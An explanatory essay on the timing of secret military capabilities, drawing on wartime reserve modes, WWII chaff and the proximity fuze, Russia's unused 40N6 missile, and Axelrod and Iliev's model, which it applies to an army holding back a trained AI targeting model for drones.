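Armed forces deliberately hold back some features of their electronics. The US military's 2012 doctrine publication *Electronic warfare* defines wartime reserve modes as features and procedures of sensors, radios, weapons and other equipment that work well if enemy commanders don't know or understand them beforehand. An enemy who did know about them could exploit or neutralise them. Forces therefore save them for war or an emergency and seldom, if ever, use them earlier. The US military replaced this publication in 2020, according to Army Times' *Changes to electronic warfare document impacts all US service branches* (2020), but kept the definition almost unchanged.

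A radar may have frequencies or pulse patterns that its crew never transmits in peacetime. If nobody has recorded these signals, an enemy aircraft's library of known radars has no entry for them. Once the crew uses them, the surprise may last only days if the enemy can update its library as quickly as the US Air Force aims to in an emergency. Using them to track a single reconnaissance aircraft would waste that surprise.

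An army could hold back a trained AI model in the same way. It could fly drones with an ordinary model and keep a better one on a server until a major offensive, so that any drone captured before then would contain only the ordinary model's weights. As of early December 2026, no military appears to have publicly described doing this, so the evidence on holding capabilities back comes from older technology.

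### Two secrets of the Second World War

British officials argued over whether to use strips of metal foil against German radar, as they had over whether to risk the H2S radar above Germany. In 1942 British scientists showed that bombers could confuse German radar by dropping the strips in large numbers. Each strip was about 27 cm long, half the wavelength of the radar that directed many German guns and night fighters, because a strip of that length returns an especially strong echo. The strips could have gone into use that year, but officials held them back for more than a year because they feared German bombers would use the same trick against British radar. German engineers had made the same discovery, and their leaders held it back for the same reason.

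By mid-1943 Germany had far fewer bombers to spare for attacks on Britain, so retaliation was less of a threat. On the night of 24 July, 791 British bombers set out for Hamburg and dropped foil on the way. Twelve of them, or 1.5%, didn't return. In earlier raids on the city, Britain had lost about 6% of the aircraft it sent. At that rate it would have lost about 48 bombers, so the foil may have saved about 36.

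German bombers dropped foil over England that autumn. Germany also fitted its night fighters with a new radar whose longer wavelength made the existing strips much less effective. In March 1944 the British lost 95 of 795 aircraft in a raid on Nuremberg, though bright moonlight also helped the German pilots. Germany already had the idea of using foil, so the British delay hadn't kept it secret, but the delay may still have been sensible because it postponed German use of foil until Britain had less to lose.

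The proximity fuze was a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell that picked up the echo of its own signal from a nearby aircraft and set off the shell. In 1943 about a quarter of the US Navy's 5-inch anti-aircraft shells had the fuze, and the navy credited them with 51% of the hits, so each was about three times as effective as a shell with an ordinary time fuze. The Allied chiefs of staff worried that Germany would copy the fuze from a dud, and barred its use wherever the enemy could recover one. Ships fired it over the sea, and in summer 1944 gunners on the English coast fired it at V-1 flying bombs, with the duds falling into the Channel or on friendly ground. Allied artillery did not begin using it against German troops on land until December 1944, less than five months before Germany surrendered.

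The Allies got almost two years of use from the fuze with little risk of exposing it. Ukraine can make a similar compromise with drones. An interceptor used against Shaheds over Ukrainian cities nearly always falls on Ukrainian territory, so a secret model is safer in it than in an attack drone that crashes behind Russian lines.

### A missile Russia has not fired

Russia may be holding back its longest-range air defence missile, the 40N6, which it has not used in Ukraine. According to RUSI, the missile has its own radar seeker and climbs high before coming down on its target, so an aircraft can't escape by diving. Russia has also fired the cheaper, shorter-range 48N6 only sparingly.

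RUSI describes Russia as withholding some of its more capable systems but doesn't give a reason. For the 40N6 missile, secrecy is a plausible one, because Western receivers could record its seeker's transmissions and debris could fall on Ukrainian territory. But Russia may also have few of these missiles, or few suitable targets for them. The 40N6 threatens large aircraft such as tankers far behind the front, and Ukrainian pilots mostly survive by flying very low.

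Army Recognition's *Russian MoD Confirms Deployment of Autonomous S-400 Missiles in Ukraine Conflict* (2023) reports that Russia's defence ministry announced the use of new S-400 missiles with radar seekers. This does not necessarily contradict RUSI, because the announcement may have referred to the smaller 9M96 rather than the 40N6. The S-400 can fire both missiles, and both have radar seekers.

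### A rule for when to act

In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod worked out a general answer to when to use a secret advantage. He noticed that double agents, cracked codes and new weapons all pose the same problem, because using them to surprise an enemy risks giving them away. He illustrated the problem with a dice game in which a player had to keep paying to stay in. The best plan was to wait for a 3 or higher, which was worth $8.25 on average. A player who held out for a 6 lost $3 on average.

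Axelrod later adapted the model to cyberattacks with Rumen Iliev. Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider someone who knows of a flaw in an opponent's computers and decides once a year whether to exploit it. The model works as well for a radar mode or an AI model, and it uses these quantities:

- s is what is at stake this year. The owner knows this year's stakes, but for later years knows only how likely each level is.
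- T is the threshold. The owner uses the capability whenever s is at least T.
- Pr(s≥T) is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year.
- G(T) is the average gain when they do.
- P, the persistence, is the chance that the capability will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it now.
- S, the stealth, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it.
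- w is what a gain next year is worth today. At 0.9, the owner values next year's gain 10% less than the same gain now.
- V is the value of having the capability and following the rule.

If the owner uses the capability, it gains G(T) on average. With probability S the capability survives and is worth V again next year, which is worth wV today. The total is G(T) + wSV. If the owner waits, it has only the future value, wPV. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

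V = Pr(s≥T)·[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s≥T)]·wPV

Moving every term with V to the left gives

V·[1 − wP + Pr(s≥T)·w(P − S)] = Pr(s≥T)·G(T)

and dividing by the bracket gives the formula in the paper:

V = Pr(s≥T)·G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)·w(P − S)]

The owner tries each threshold and picks the one with the highest V. If a die roll sets the stakes each year, and w = 0.9, P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, the denominator is 0.28 + 0.36·Pr(s≥T).

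| Threshold | Chance of use each year | Average gain per use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3.5 | 5.47 |
| 2 | 83% | 4.0 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 67% | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.0 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 33% | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 6 | 17% | 6.0 | 2.94 |

The best threshold is 3, with a value of 5.77. Using the capability lowers its chance of surviving from 0.8 to 0.4, which reduces the owner's expected future value by w(P − S)V = 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.08. A roll of 3 gains more than this loss, while a roll of 2 gains slightly less.

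The table also suggests that being too cautious can lose more value than being too hasty. An owner who used the capability every year would lose about 5% of the best possible value, whereas one who waited for a 6 would lose almost half. Half the time, the capability would expire before a 6 came up.

### What makes waiting worthwhile

Persistence and stealth both make a capability more valuable, but persistence raises the threshold for using it and stealth lowers it. An owner can wait for an important occasion if the capability will stay secret while unused, but has little reason to wait if it can be used without being noticed.

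| Persistence | Stealth | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

In the last row, use doesn't shorten the capability's life, so the owner should use it every year. The Allies came close to this situation by firing the proximity fuze over the sea.

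Rare but very important events also make patience more worthwhile. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the die's numbers with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With the same w, P and S, the best policy is to wait for stakes of at least 8, which means a roll of 4 or higher instead of 3 or higher. A military that fears one decisive war more than any number of small clashes therefore has good reason to save its best secrets for that war.

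Real values of P and S are hard to find for weapons, but computer security provides rough ones. Over three years, outsiders independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the flaws in two web browsers, which implies a yearly persistence (P) of about 0.98. Attacks that exploit unknown flaws last 312 days on average before discovery. If the risk of discovery were the same every day, about 31% would survive a full year, so S would be about 0.31. With these two values, the best threshold for the ordinary die is 4.

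Axelrod and Iliev compare the model with real decisions, including the use of Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. They argue that Stuxnet had low persistence because it relied on four unknown flaws, so its makers were right to use it early. But if each flaw had a 98% chance of lasting the year, the chance that all four would last was above 90%. The flaws may have been less durable than those in the browsers, but the example shows how easily someone who knows the outcome can choose values that fit it.

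Axelrod and Iliev also think China acted too soon in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earths to Japan in a dispute over a fishing captain. China supplied 97% of the world's exports of these materials, which electronics makers need, and Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries then invested in their own mines, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China couldn't use the same pressure again. But in 2025 China restricted rare earths once more, and several carmakers had to halt production. Other countries had known since 2010 that they depended too heavily on China, but ending that dependence took far longer than the two expected. An army could likewise overestimate how quickly an enemy that has seen a new weapon can build a countermeasure.

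### What an unused model fails to learn

In the die example, the gain from a use is simply the number rolled, but Axelrod and Iliev note that real gains also include indirect effects. For an AI system, one such effect is data for improving the next version. A model that stays on a server stays secret but learns nothing from combat. As an illustration, suppose that every use yields data worth 1, as much as a success when the stakes are lowest. The formula becomes

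V = Pr(s≥T)·[G(T) + 1] ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s≥T)·w(P − S)]

In the die example, a threshold of 1 is now worth 7.03, a threshold of 2 is worth 7.18 and a threshold of 3 is worth 7.05. The best threshold falls from 3 to 2, and the value rises from 5.77 to about 7.18. Thresholds of 2 and 3 were already nearly equal in value, so data worth 0.15 would have been enough to cause the shift. The owner would use the capability every year only if the data were worth at least about 2.2 per use.

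An unused model can also lose accuracy even if the enemy doesn't know it exists. If Russian crews put cages on their tanks because of other drones, a held-back model that wasn't trained on caged tanks becomes less accurate too. If this lowers the persistence in the example from 0.8 to 0.6 and leaves the stealth at 0.4, using the model every year becomes the best policy by a small margin.

The army can avoid some of this loss by testing and retraining the secret model on video that other drones have already recorded, as Ukraine does with footage from its DELTA system. This would keep the model up to date on new cages and camouflage without revealing anything. But the recordings can't show how the enemy would react to the model itself, for example by building decoys designed to fool it. So in the illustration, the data worth 1 should include only what the army can't get from its other drones.

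Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a completely secret weapon is likely to perform poorly, and may not work at all, if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Russian crews have learned in combat how many interceptors to fire at an ATACMS missile, but they have no publicly known combat experience with the 40N6.

### Showing a capability to influence a rival

A secret weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter a nuclear attack but doesn't tell anyone in time. If a government only announces that it can disable an enemy's missiles, the enemy may not believe it. A demonstration is more convincing, but it also gives the enemy a better chance to develop countermeasures. Robert Work, then US deputy defence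 secretary, summed up the Pentagon's approach: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Hidden weapons can make war more likely. Mahnken argues in *Selective Disclosure* that a rival that doesn't account for America's secret capabilities may become overconfident and decide to use force.

Brendan Green and Austin Long suggest that a government should be more willing to reveal a capability it could replace, especially if the rival is likely to respond slowly or badly. They give two examples from the Cold War. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. Secrecy made sense because the capability was unusual and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the flaws it exploited fairly easily. In 1983, the United States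 published its recordings of Soviet air defence radio after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The recordings showed that Soviet leaders were lying, but also revealed that the United States could listen to those radios. However, the United States had other ways of listening, and new procedures and encryption would have been expensive for the Soviet Union.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) work out how the argument applies to long periods of peaceful rivalry and test it on Cold War efforts to track submarines. The United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s but kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring eventually revealed it, the Soviet Union did respond, and the United States took years to recover even part of the ability. Green and Long conclude that the whole case fits their theory,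 but one detailed history can't show how well the theory would predict other decisions.

Axelrod noted in 1979 that if a secret has some chance of leaking each year and important events are years apart, it may well leak before the next one. An owner who expects a long peace therefore has a reason to use the secret to influence what the rival builds. War on the Rocks describes the American decision to reveal the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as a successful example of making a rival doubt its weapons and waste money.

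In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen writes that revealing a secret in a crisis can be worthwhile when it replaces military action, reduces the risk in a dangerous confrontation or makes up for weakness on the battlefield.

A government can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Holmes suggests convincing a rival that a missile can hit ships at a certain range without giving away the technical data. In the 1980s the United States apparently fed Soviet intelligence misleading details about stealth aircraft while letting it see that the technology was real. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth aircraft. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the deception increased the technology's "stealth", the chance that a capability left unused now will still be usable later.

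Convincing a rival that a capability is real may be harder with AI. A video of a drone finding a tank doesn't prove that the drone chose the target itself, and companies have exaggerated so often that a rival may dismiss even a true claim. A live demonstration would be more convincing, but the rival could record it and might learn where the model fails.

### Could showing it help others to copy it?

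In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog object to Green and Long that a rival who can't counter a revealed capability may still be able to copy it, as may countries outside the original rivalry. Knowing that an approach works saves them from spending years on ones that don't.

Green and Long reply in the same exchange. Their theory can accommodate part of the objection if a rival's response includes copying as well as countermeasures. Copying by other countries is harder to accommodate, because a government that has carefully judged how its main rival will respond may know much less about how other countries will.

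The danger also depends on how easily the technology can be copied. Foil strips were easy to copy once seen, whereas a stealth fighter takes many years to copy even with stolen plans. A trained model falls in between. Outsiders can't reconstruct its weights from a demonstration, but they may recognise the general method and train their own version, just as people could repeat the trick that beat KataGo after reading the game records.

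### Where the model is too simple

Axelrod and Iliev assume that the owner of a capability knows what is at stake now and how often bigger occasions will come, but commanders rarely know this. A general whose troops are under attack will probably think today's battle is the important one, and a planner who wants to save the weapon for a larger war can't show when that war will start. Axelrod warned that leaders tend to be overconfident about predicting opponents just when the stakes become large. The people deciding may not even know what capabilities they have. One American wargame designer called secret capabilities "magic pixie dust" because players had to trust that the capabilities existed without learning what they did.

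The enemy in the model is passive and affects the result only through P and S, but a real enemy can try to provoke an early use. The 2012 US doctrine includes electronic probing, or transmitting signals at an enemy's equipment to learn how it works. An army could also send cheap drones towards a radar, hoping that a nervous crew will switch to its reserve mode. If the enemy may have the same secret, waiting also risks letting the enemy strike first. Axelrod and Iliev leave a two-sided version of the model to future research.

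Axelrod and Iliev consider what happens when more people search for flaws. Someone else is then more likely to find a given flaw, so its persistence falls and its owner should use it sooner. If AI makes flaws in military software easier to find, the same reasoning suggests that armies will keep fewer of them in reserve. Stealth may not fall as far, since a discovery doesn't lead to an immediate repair. In one study that Axelrod and Iliev cite, about 30% of publicly known software flaws still had no fix after a month.

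The model also assumes that the army has only one such capability and loses it permanently once it stops working. An army with several similar secrets loses less by exposing one, which is why Green and Long pay so much attention to uniqueness. Software can also often be repaired. Suppose that whenever the capability stops working, an update has a chance r of restoring it before the next year. The chance of having a working version next year is then P + r(1 − P) if the capability is not used and S + r(1 − S) if it is, so the difference shrinks from P − S to (1 − r)(P − S).

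| Chance that an update restores the capability | Best threshold | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5.77 |
| 50% | 2 | 9.80 |
| 90% | 1 | 22.73 |

If the chance of repair is 90%, the owner in the die example should use the capability every year, even when the stakes are lowest. An army that can retrain its drones' models within weeks is perhaps close to that position, but a crew that has to wait months for a routine software change probably isn't.
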